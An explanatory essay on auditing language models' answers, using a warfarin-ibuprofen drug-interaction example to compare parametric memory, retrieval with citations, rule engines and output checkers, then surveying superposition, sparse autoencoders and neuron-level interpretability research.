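# Auditing neural models: the limits of reading their representations and the use of external symbolic structure

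## What an audit of a model's answer has to establish

Auditing a neural model's answer means finding out where the answer came from, whether it is right, and what anyone could do about it if it is wrong. These models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions by producing more text. The information they learn from this text is stored in millions or billions of numbers, none of which is labeled with a topic such as "drug interactions". An accountant auditing a company can ask for the invoice behind a figure. Researchers disagree about what could serve as a comparable record for a model's answer, and some doubt that an auditor needs one.

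### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks a language model whether a patient on warfarin may take ibuprofen. Warfarin slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen, a common painkiller, is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). Taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding.

The program first splits the question into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and notes that technical terms tend to break into several, so "ibuprofen" may well be split. The program then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training has adjusted these embeddings so that tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings.

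The lists then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to more than 100 in current models. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, also called an MLP. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, the program computes a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the second token's value the program adds to the first token's list. The numbers at "ibuprofen" can therefore come to reflect that "warfarin" appeared earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It maps the list to a longer one, applies a simple non-linear function, and shrinks the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, a unit that outputs a single number for each token.

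The whole computation fits in two lines, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026). Write $h_\ell$ for the list of numbers at one position after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward network. Each layer adds to the running total instead of replacing it. After the last layer, $L$, the program computes a probability for every token that might come next:

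$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_L)).$$

Here $\operatorname{LN}$ rescales the list, $W_U$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, until it picks a token that marks the end. How it picks matters to an auditor because, unless the operator has set it to always take the most likely token, the same question can get a "no" on one run and a hedged "yes" on another, even though the model has not changed.

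A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same for every question. Its activations, such as $h_\ell$ or the output of a neuron, are the numbers it computes from the weights for a particular text. According to Barolo, about two-thirds of the weights belong to the feed-forward networks. A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its weights alone, without any document or database.

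### Patterns, units and symbols

The simplest way for numbers like these to store the fact that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin would be to give each concept its own unit, with one for warfarin, one for ibuprofen and one for bleeding. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation and noted that it is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. They contrasted it with a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. A distributed network learns something new by changing many connections very slightly. Because every connection helps to store many patterns, nobody can point to the place where any one pattern is stored.

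In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, its predictions about gorillas change too. In a local scheme they would not change unless the designer added some extra process. Whether the change is desirable depends on the case. A network that learns that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin should also rate naproxen, another NSAID, as riskier with warfarin, but it should not do the same for paracetamol. Paracetamol is also a painkiller, but the NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* lists it as safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain.

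Researchers who study the internals of language models usually talk about features, which are properties of the input that a network represents. They model a feature as a direction in activation space. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions by letting these directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Unlike a unit reserved for one concept, an explicit symbol has a meaning that people have fixed by convention, outside any network. A program can copy, compare and look up symbols exactly, as it can with hospitals' drug codes. Symbols can be combined into a triple, which states a basic fact as a subject, relation and object, such as (ibuprofen, is a, NSAID). A knowledge graph is a database of triples, ideally each with a recorded source.

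A rule states what follows when certain facts hold. For this very case Malone, Horn and Hansten, in *Warfarin + NSAIDs*, drew up a table of yes-or-no questions for clinicians, and HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support* recast it as a worked example for software. (HL7 is an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data.) One branch, put into logical notation for a patient $p$ and a drug $d$, looks like this:

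$$\text{takes}(p, \text{warfarin}) \land \text{isa}(d, \text{NSAID}) \land \lnot\,\text{topicalDiclofenac}(d) \land \lnot\,\text{protected}(p) \land \text{age}(p) > 65 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{useOnlyIfBenefitOutweighsRisk}(p, d)$$

Topical diclofenac is an NSAID that patients rub on the skin, and little of it reaches the blood. "Protected" means the patient also takes a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid, or misoprostol. Both may lower the risk of bleeding in the gut.

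A proof is a series of steps, each of which is either a given fact or follows from earlier steps by a stated rule, so a program can check it line by line. For example, if a 70-year-old takes warfarin and neither protective drug, and ibuprofen is an NSAID other than topical diclofenac, then the conclusion of the branch above follows. The proof consists of those facts and the rule.

The provenance of an answer is the record of the sources and steps from which a system derived it. A trace is the list of sources and steps that a person or program offers as the derivation. A trace can differ from the provenance, and much of the dispute over auditing is about how often it does.

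### What an auditor asks

An auditor with one answer on the desk has four questions:

- What did the answer rest on?
- How did it follow from that?
- Is it right?
- If it is wrong, can someone correct the error without side effects?

Accuracy helps establish only one of these, and only on average. If a model gets 97 of 100 drug questions right, a pharmacist can't tell from that score which three it got wrong. An answer can also be right without any basis. A model that replied "no" to every question about combining drugs would correctly warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, but it would also wrongly warn against taking paracetamol with warfarin.

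Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a network. An auditor may use it, but can also audit a system of rules that contains no network. A researcher can learn a lot about how a model handles grammar without settling any question about warfarin. An explanation is an account of why a model gave its answer, sometimes written by the model itself. An auditor treats it as testimony, which may or may not be accurate.

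The question about a correction's side effects tends to get less attention than the others, perhaps because it only comes up after something has gone wrong. Suppose a model gives bad advice about ibuprofen and an engineer adjusts its weights until the advice is good. The auditor needs to know how the adjustment affected the model's answers about naproxen and paracetamol, and its answers to questions nobody thought to test.

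### One question, four records

The 70-year-old in the earlier example takes warfarin, has no history of ulcers and takes neither protective drug. Four systems could each advise this patient not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees, but leave quite different material for an auditor to examine.

When a model answers from parametric memory, it receives the question and writes its advice from its weights. The operator can save the question, the text, the probability of each token and, with access to the weights, every activation in every layer. This record is complete in the sense that anyone with the same weights and settings can repeat the calculation. But the calculation consists of unlabelled numbers, which can't be read as a list of sources for the advice.

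In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. For a question about warfarin, one passage might come from the NHS, which tells patients on the drug not to take aspirin or ibuprofen unless a doctor has said it is OK. Another might come from *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the summary of the US label for Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, which warns that the drug can cause major or fatal bleeding. The record now includes the search, the passages, their dates and the link from each claim to a passage. The NHS last reviewed its page in April 2022 and set the next review for April 2025, which an auditor may want to follow up.

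A rule engine over a knowledge graph applies stored rules to stored facts. It looks up the patient's drugs and age, finds ibuprofen among the NSAIDs and works through the rule's branches. Under HL7's rule, topical diclofenac needs no special precautions. Any other NSAID calls for a risk assessment if the patient takes a protective drug. If the patient takes no protective drug and is over 65, has had an ulcer or bleed, or takes certain other medicines, the result is "use only if benefit outweighs risk". This is the result for the 70-year-old. In the machine-readable version, HL7's *Warfarin NSAIDs Order Sign Recommendation*, the check starts when a clinician signs an order, and coded lists define which products count as warfarin or as NSAIDs.

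Such an engine can record each fact it used, the branch it took and the version of the rule. It can also attach the experts' notes on the evidence, such as the statement by Malone and colleagues that the extent to which older age is an independent risk factor "is not firmly established". The record also includes premises about what the patient does *not* take. If the patient buys a proton pump inhibitor over the counter and nobody enters it, an engine that treats a missing entry as a "no" will take the wrong branch, and its record will show the premise that caused the error.

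The model writes its advice as before, and a separate checker tests it. The model or another program first restates the advice in a form the checker can process. The checker then compares it with a specification, a formal statement of what an acceptable answer must satisfy. For warfarin, the specification might forbid recommending an oral NSAID without first sending the patient to a doctor. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of this kind, which can check, restrict, repair or reject what a model proposes. Their guarantees hold relative to the specification. The record contains the restated advice, the specification and the verdict, but not how the model arrived at the advice.

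A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system joins a neural network to explicit facts, rules, programs or proof checkers. Examples include a model with a checker and a rule engine that relies on a network to read a patient's notes.

A citation is correct when its source supports the claim, and faithful when it reports what the system used to reach the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a page that supports this. The output looks the same whether the model took the answer from the page or recalled it from parametric memory and then found a matching page. Similarly, the model could have based its ibuprofen advice on the NHS passage or matched the passage to the advice afterwards. The warning from the Coumadin label mentions no painkiller, so citing it for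 the same claim would be incorrect.

A similar distinction applies to traces. An executed trace lists steps that a machine ran to produce the answer, as the rule engine's does. An after-the-fact trace is created once the answer, or the model that gives it, exists. Examples include citations that a second search adds to a finished text and rules that researchers fit to a trained network's behaviour.

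A single system can contain both an executed trace and a gap. If a network reads the patient's notes and outputs the symbol "takes warfarin", the executed trace starts from that symbol. Marra and colleagues point out that such a trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not show how the network produced its symbols.

### Three positions

Some researchers would supply the missing structure from outside the model. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) argues that combining neural networks with formal reasoning can remedy the unreliability of current AI. The paper's options include having a network communicate with a knowledge graph and using a proof assistant to check a language model's outputs. On this view, an auditor should be able to inspect facts and rules, and correct one by editing it.

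Others would read the network itself. Anthropic (2023) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, and reasoning from those to its overall behaviour. If that works, an auditor could tell what the activations behind the advice on ibuprofen represent, and could then use the first of the four records.

A third group would check the output without explaining the network. On this view, the patient needs sound advice, and a good enough test can establish that the advice is sound without tracing how the model produced it. This approach depends largely on whether anyone can specify what "sound" means. A program can check a mathematical proof, but for advice about a drug interaction, somebody has to decide what goes into the specification.

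Experiments can bear on most of the disagreements between these camps. If an engineer can find the weights behind one fact and change that fact alone, there is less reason to move facts out of the network. If cited sources and written reasoning often play no part in producing an answer, they are weaker evidence of where it came from than they appear. If a hybrid system's symbol "takes warfarin" responds to something other than patients taking warfarin, the system will reason correctly from a false premise. Experiments can also test whether a pharmacist with a trace on the screen catches more errors than one without.

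## The case that knowledge in a neural network has no readable location

Hinton and colleagues observed that nobody can point to where a distributed network stores a pattern. A stronger claim is that no such place exists. If that is true, an auditor can't learn what a model's advice about ibuprofen rested on by examining the model's internals.

### A dispute from 1988

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) bases a theory of how people think on distributed representation. Connectionism is the modelling of thought with networks of simple units. In Smolensky's theory, intuitive knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between units, and even the concepts that people can name are distributed over many units. Smolensky concluded that a complete, formal and precise description of the system is generally feasible only at the level of the units, and that descriptions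 in terms of concepts must be incomplete, informal or approximate. He granted that knowledge written as sentences and rules has the advantage that many people can access it and check whether a conclusion follows.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks lack symbols with parts. Someone who can grasp that warfarin alters the effect of ibuprofen can also grasp that ibuprofen alters the effect of warfarin, which makes sense if both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. They concluded that minds must operate on structured symbols, and that a network could at most be the machinery that runs a symbol system. If they were right about networks, an auditor who looked inside one would not find sentences to read.

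Smolensky's later reply, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a method for storing variable-value pairs in a set of units, each of which computes the product of a feature of the variable and a feature of the value. This makes the auditor's problem subtler, because a network could hold a triple such as (ibuprofen, is a, NSAID) with its structure intact and still have no unit reserved for it.

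### More features than dimensions

A feature can be recoverable even when it is spread over several units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored along the axes of a two-unit layer. If this code is rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features. But the two directions are still at right angles, so anyone who finds the rotation can reverse it and recover both features. No rotation can fully separate the features when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions, because their directions cannot all be at right angles. In a plane, a third direction must overlap at least one of the first two.

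Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to find out whether training produces such overlaps. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each the strength of one feature. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the input into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover it:

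$$x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets. The column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features. Written out for one feature, the quantity inside the ReLU is

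$$\lVert w_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i.$$

The leading term is the feature's own signal. The sum is interference, the amount that other features contribute to this feature's readout. Another feature contributes nothing only if its direction is at right angles to this feature's direction.

Without the ReLU, the network is linear and gains nothing from overlapping features, so it keeps the $m$ most important ones and drops the rest. With the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues got the same result when features were always active. As they made the features sparser, the network began to store more than $m$ of them. In runs with 20 features and five dimensions, it first arranged some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and then in other shapes. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced core results.

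Overlap causes little error when features are sparse, because a leak does lasting harm mainly when two features are active at once. If only one is active, it leaks only into features whose output should be zero. The ReLU removes any negative leak, and a slightly negative $b$ can cancel a small positive one. If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, a given pair is active together with probability $p^2$. For features that are each active on one in a thousand inputs, that is one in a million.

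Large networks also have far more room for slight overlaps than the plane suggests. Take lists of $m$ random plus and minus signs, scaled to length one. The inner product of two such lists is the average of $m$ coin flips, and the chance that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ lists there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so a set with no pair over the limit must exist whenever

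$$N \le e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at least 28,000 directions if the angle between any two is within about six degrees of a right angle (a tolerance of 0.1). Doubling the dimensions squares that minimum, to about 780 million.

That count somewhat overstates the network's capacity, because small overlaps between pairs of directions can add up to serious interference when many features are active together. Elhage and colleagues used results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, to bound what their network can recover. For a fixed sparsity, the number of features grows only in proportion to $m$. If each feature is active one time in a thousand, the formula gives about 145 features per dimension, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. Even so, a layer with thousands of dimensions could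 hold hundreds of thousands of features.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case fits on a sheet of paper. Put three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and set $b = 0$. Any two of them have an inner product of $-\tfrac12$, so

$$W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

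If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the product is $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and the ReLU turns it into $(1, 0, 0)$, so the network recovers all three feature values from two numbers without error. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the product is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$, and the network outputs each at half its true strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and $h$ is zero. As Shi and colleagues note, $h$ is also zero when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

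For features that are either fully on or off, the expected squared error of this arrangement is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. Giving two features a dimension each and always reading the third as zero has an expected error of $p$. At $p = 0.01$, the error from sharing is about 66 times smaller. Dropping one feature gives the smaller error once each feature is active more than about 46% of the time.

Now suppose an engineer wants the network to forget feature 1 and removes everything in $h$ that lies along its direction:

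$$h' = h - (w_1 \cdot h)\,w_1.$$

| Active features | Readout before | Readout after erasing direction 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.75, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.75, 0) |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

This removes feature 1, as intended, but it also changes feature 2, which falls from 1 to 0.75 when it is active alone and rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when feature 1 is also active. When feature 3 is also active, feature 2 disappears, because $w_2 + w_3$ points exactly opposite to $w_1$.

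The overlap between $w_1$ and $w_2$ that caused the erasure to weaken feature 2 also distorts the auditor's measurements. An auditor who measures $h$ along $w_1$ while only feature 2 is active gets $-\tfrac12$, although feature 1 is absent. This reading is the inner product $w_1 \cdot w_2$, and its square, $\tfrac14$, is the fraction of feature 2 lost in the erasure. Both would be zero if $w_1$ and $w_2$ were at right angles.

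The side effects can also appear where a tester would be unlikely to look. In networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, features that tend to occur together lay at right angles where possible, while features that rarely occur together overlapped. If the same is true of language models, an engineer who erases something about ibuprofen may do less damage to naproxen than to some topic that never comes up in the same conversation.

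### From overlap to "no address"

The argument against finding facts inside a network can now run in four steps:

1. A network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units.
2. No set of units is privileged. A different set of axes would describe the same activations equally well.
3. Activations therefore have no unique decomposition into features.
4. A fact is built out of features, so it has no address, meaning a set of numbers that holds this fact and nothing else.

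In large models, the claim that features outnumber units is still a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in toy networks and wrote that it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. They had good reason to suspect that superposition does carry over, since language models store information about people who come up less than once in a million tokens, and features that rare can overlap with very little harm. At a model's output, the matrix $W_U$ has one row per token and far more rows than each row has entries, so the rows must overlap if every token counts as a feature. Shi and colleagues report a test by Liu and colleagues that treats tokens as features. A toy model predicted that a language model's error would fall in proportion to one over its width, and the fitted exponent was 0.91 where the theory predicts 1. But that test did not measure the layers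 between input and output, where a model would do most of its processing of a question about drugs.

The usual evidence for superposition in those layers is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons could also have other causes. Features at right angles to each other will produce them if the features don't line up with the neurons. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found polysemantic neurons even in networks with room for every feature to have its own direction. Random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and training may leave them there. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from each cause.

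The premise about privileged units is true of some parts of a model and false of others. In the toy network, multiplying $W$ by any rotation $O$ changes the numbers in $h$ but not the output, because $(OW)^{\top}(OW) = W^{\top}W$. A single coordinate of $h$ therefore has no particular meaning, and the same is true of a language model's running total $h_\ell$. The neurons in the feed-forward networks are different because a non-linear function acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change what the network computes. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the toy network's middle layer, many neurons came to represent a single feature each. Other neurons were shared between features, and sharing increased as features became sparser. In 2026, researchers reopened the question of how often neurons in large language models represent one thing.

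One way of splitting up the activations can be better than the others even where no units are privileged. A rotation changes the coordinates of the three directions in the plane but leaves them 120 degrees apart. Suppose each of the three features is active 1% of the time. About 99% of non-zero activations will then come from one feature alone and lie on one of three rays, so someone who had never seen $W$ could find the directions by plotting the activations. The sparsity that makes overlap useful also makes the directions recoverable. This is a serious problem for the opacity argument, and it is why researchers have put so much effort into sparse autoencoders.

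In a real layer, many features may be active at once in thousands of dimensions, so no plot will show the feature directions as spokes. Shi and colleagues distinguish reading a feature's strength when its direction is known from finding the direction in the first place. Theorems guarantee success at finding directions only under assumptions about the data, and nobody has shown that language models satisfy those assumptions. A method can also reconstruct activations accurately from the wrong directions. Researchers can compare the result with the true features in a toy model, but a language model's true features are unknown, so nobody has proven that the decomposition is unique or that it isn't.

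Some features may not be single directions at all. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models of quantities that vary along curves and of concepts that take up several dimensions. In principle, the packing could be odder still. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to store two numbers between 0 and 1 in a single number:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}.$$

With $Z = 10$, $x = 0.34$ and $y = 0.72$, the result is 0.372. The first digit after the decimal point gives $x$ rounded down to one decimal place, and the remaining digits give $y$. Measuring how far an activation extends along a direction would not separate $x$ from $y$. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such schemes widely, and think that researchers could reverse-engineer one like any other computation. Curved features weaken the argument's picture of overlapping directions, but they hardly make auditing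 easier.

The recovery experiments are not enough to support the last step, from features to facts, because they concern features in activations. A model's knowledge that ibuprofen is an NSAID lies in the weights that turn one activation into another. In a separate, more relevant experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with only 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones, so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network computed more than 20 by sharing neurons between them. Changing the weights of a shared neuron affects every computation that uses it. This supports the view that a fact need not have its own weights, though computing an absolute value is very different from storing a fact about drugs.

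### Hard to read, or unreadable in principle

The three-feature network looked worse than it was because the engineer and the auditor used crude tools. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the built-in readout gives 0.5 for each. A better decoder, which uses all three directions and the fact that no more than two features are ever active, recovers both at full strength, because only one such combination produces that $h$. Overlap does damage when the engineer edits without knowing what else is active. Given the information the decoder uses, the engineer could work out how much feature 1 had contributed and subtract only that, instead of everything along its direction. The readout for feature 2 would then be 1.

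The mathematics of sparse recovery also suggests that a linear test can find nothing even when a feature is present. According to Shi and colleagues, if at most $k$ features are active at once, a single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$ to recover them all reliably. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can do so with a width that grows as $k$, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 active features, $k^2$ is 10,000. In their example of two features stored in one dimension, the best linear readout misses half the variation in each, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer.

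Some information can't be recovered from $h$, such as the difference between all three features and none, but the network's later layers receive only $h$, so they can't use that difference either. Whatever does influence the answer must be in the activations and weights, where an auditor with full access can get at it. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program, whose memory is also a long run of unlabeled numbers. The parameters are a finite description of what the network does, and people do eventually work out large programs from such descriptions. The comparison is encouraging but limited. Most bytes in a program's memory stand for one thing, partly because that suits programmers and hardware, whereas nobody arranged a network's activations to be convenient.

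Superposition is also avoidable in distributed networks. Elhage and colleagues could remove it from their toy models by adding a penalty on activations, but this raised the models' error. They expected that removing it from a large language model would raise the error substantially. In a comment published with the paper, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer reported toy models in which removing superposition may not raise the error at all.

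The argument shows that an auditor can't safely read a network one unit at a time, and it gives good reasons to expect trouble with methods that treat each direction on its own. It does not show that the knowledge is unreadable in principle, but the practical difficulty is already a serious obstacle for auditors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

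Smolensky's more modest claim, that a description in human concepts may always be an approximation, also survives. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to show. An auditor who wants to show that a feature for NSAIDs was active when the model advised against ibuprofen may only need to find that feature. But to show that nothing improper contributed to the advice, the auditor would need a nearly complete list of the model's features, and Elhage and colleagues identify superposition as the main obstacle to making one.

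## The case that neural networks can be read directly

Researchers have mostly tried to make such a list by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If a language model packs many sparse features into fewer dimensions, an SAE might separate them. More recently, some researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons, which they think earlier work dismissed too soon. Others have trained models with so few connections that people can follow them one by one.

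### Sparse autoencoders

In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an SAE turns a list of activations $h$ into a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$f_i(h) = \operatorname{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

The number $f_i(h)$ is the strength of dictionary entry $i$, and $d_i$ is that entry's direction. Training adjusts $e_i$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $b$. The dictionary has $F$ entries, far more than $h$ has dimensions. Over many tokens, training minimises the average of

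$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises using many entries at once. The factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ stops the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The objective does not refer to meaning, so researchers label entries after training by looking at the texts on which they are active.

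In 2023 a team at Anthropic showed that the method could find interpretable features in a single-layer model. Templeton and colleagues then applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. One entry was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. Other entries corresponded to sarcasm, errors in code and deception. When the researchers set an entry's strength by hand, the model's output changed in ways that matched that entry's label.

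On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, few enough for an auditor to plausibly read. But the reconstruction was only guaranteed to capture 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as a third of what the model computed at that layer could be missing from the list. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues described their set of features as incomplete and said they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features captured the model's computations.

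Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features, switched on about 20 at a time at varying strengths, and trained four kinds of SAE on the sums. Each SAE had the right number of entries and the right target for how many should be active. When every feature was equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, with one matching 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

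In real text, some features are far more common than others. When Korznikov and colleagues reproduced this imbalance in an experiment, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. An SAE can reconstruct activations this well with so few true features because the most frequent 8% of features account for more than half of all feature activity in the experiment's distribution. The SAEs would probably miss a feature for a rarely discussed drug interaction.

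Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so for real activations the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with baseline SAEs whose training was restricted. One baseline fixed the dictionary directions at random values. Another randomly fixed the weights that determine when each entry is active. A third let the directions move, but only within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. In the standard test of interpretability, one language model labels an entry and another uses the label to predict where the entry will be active. The baselines scored 0.87 on this test and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The causal editing test measures whether changing a few entries changes one property of an answer and leaves related properties alone. The baselines scored 0.73 on it and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

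These results make a good label score weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses. They don't prove that trained dictionaries are noise, because each baseline left part of the SAE free to learn. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two measures in the standard suite could give an SAE a lower score the longer it trained. The labelling test held up better. On the SAE that Chanin re-tested, a difference of 0.016 between two single runs was enough to rule out chance, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, though it is a small gain from learning the whole dictionary.

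### Back to the neurons

Even a good SAE is an approximation, and whatever it fails to reconstruct may have affected the answer. Neurons don't have this problem, because they are parts of the model itself, but they have long had a reputation for being hard to interpret. In Anthropic's 2023 study of the one-layer model, a rater scored neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recalls this result and one from an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023. That project counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

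*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives two theoretical reasons for the view in its title. First, a model needs to compress information much more in the residual stream $h_\ell$, the running total that passes between layers, than in its neurons. Second, superposition in both places would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Overlapping directions in $h_\ell$ are therefore compatible with neurons that have little superposition.

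In many current models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

$$a = \operatorname{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h).$$

$h$ is the rescaled list of numbers at one position, and $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights that belong to this neuron. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. When $g \cdot h$ is well above zero, the neuron's gate is open and $a$ takes the sign of $u \cdot h$. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is another fixed list, so it can push the stream along $w$ or in the opposite direction. Cammarata counts the two signs of the activation, called poles, separately because a neuron may be positive on one kind of text and negative on another.

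Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata regards these percentages as a rough guide, and they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, one neuron activates on text about the Titanic and, more weakly, on text about other voyages and steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated, but many of them turned out to come just before the word "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

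The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out from one meaning to a neighbouring one during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that it was detecting a V shape that both share. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural features, at the same size and on the same data.

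If a neuron's meanings grew out of one another, an auditor who knows one should find the others easier to guess. Under superposition, knowing one meaning doesn't help, since features can share a neuron merely because they rarely interfere with each other. But "iy" and "do it yourself" seem related only to someone who has watched the neuron develop, and a determined analyst can find a link between almost any two things. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to the same news report. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

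### Predicting what a neuron will do

One way to test whether a label is accurate, and not merely plausible, is to use it to make predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata also works. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

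For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its average error in predicting the next token, by 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activations by which other parts of the network caused them and which parts used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

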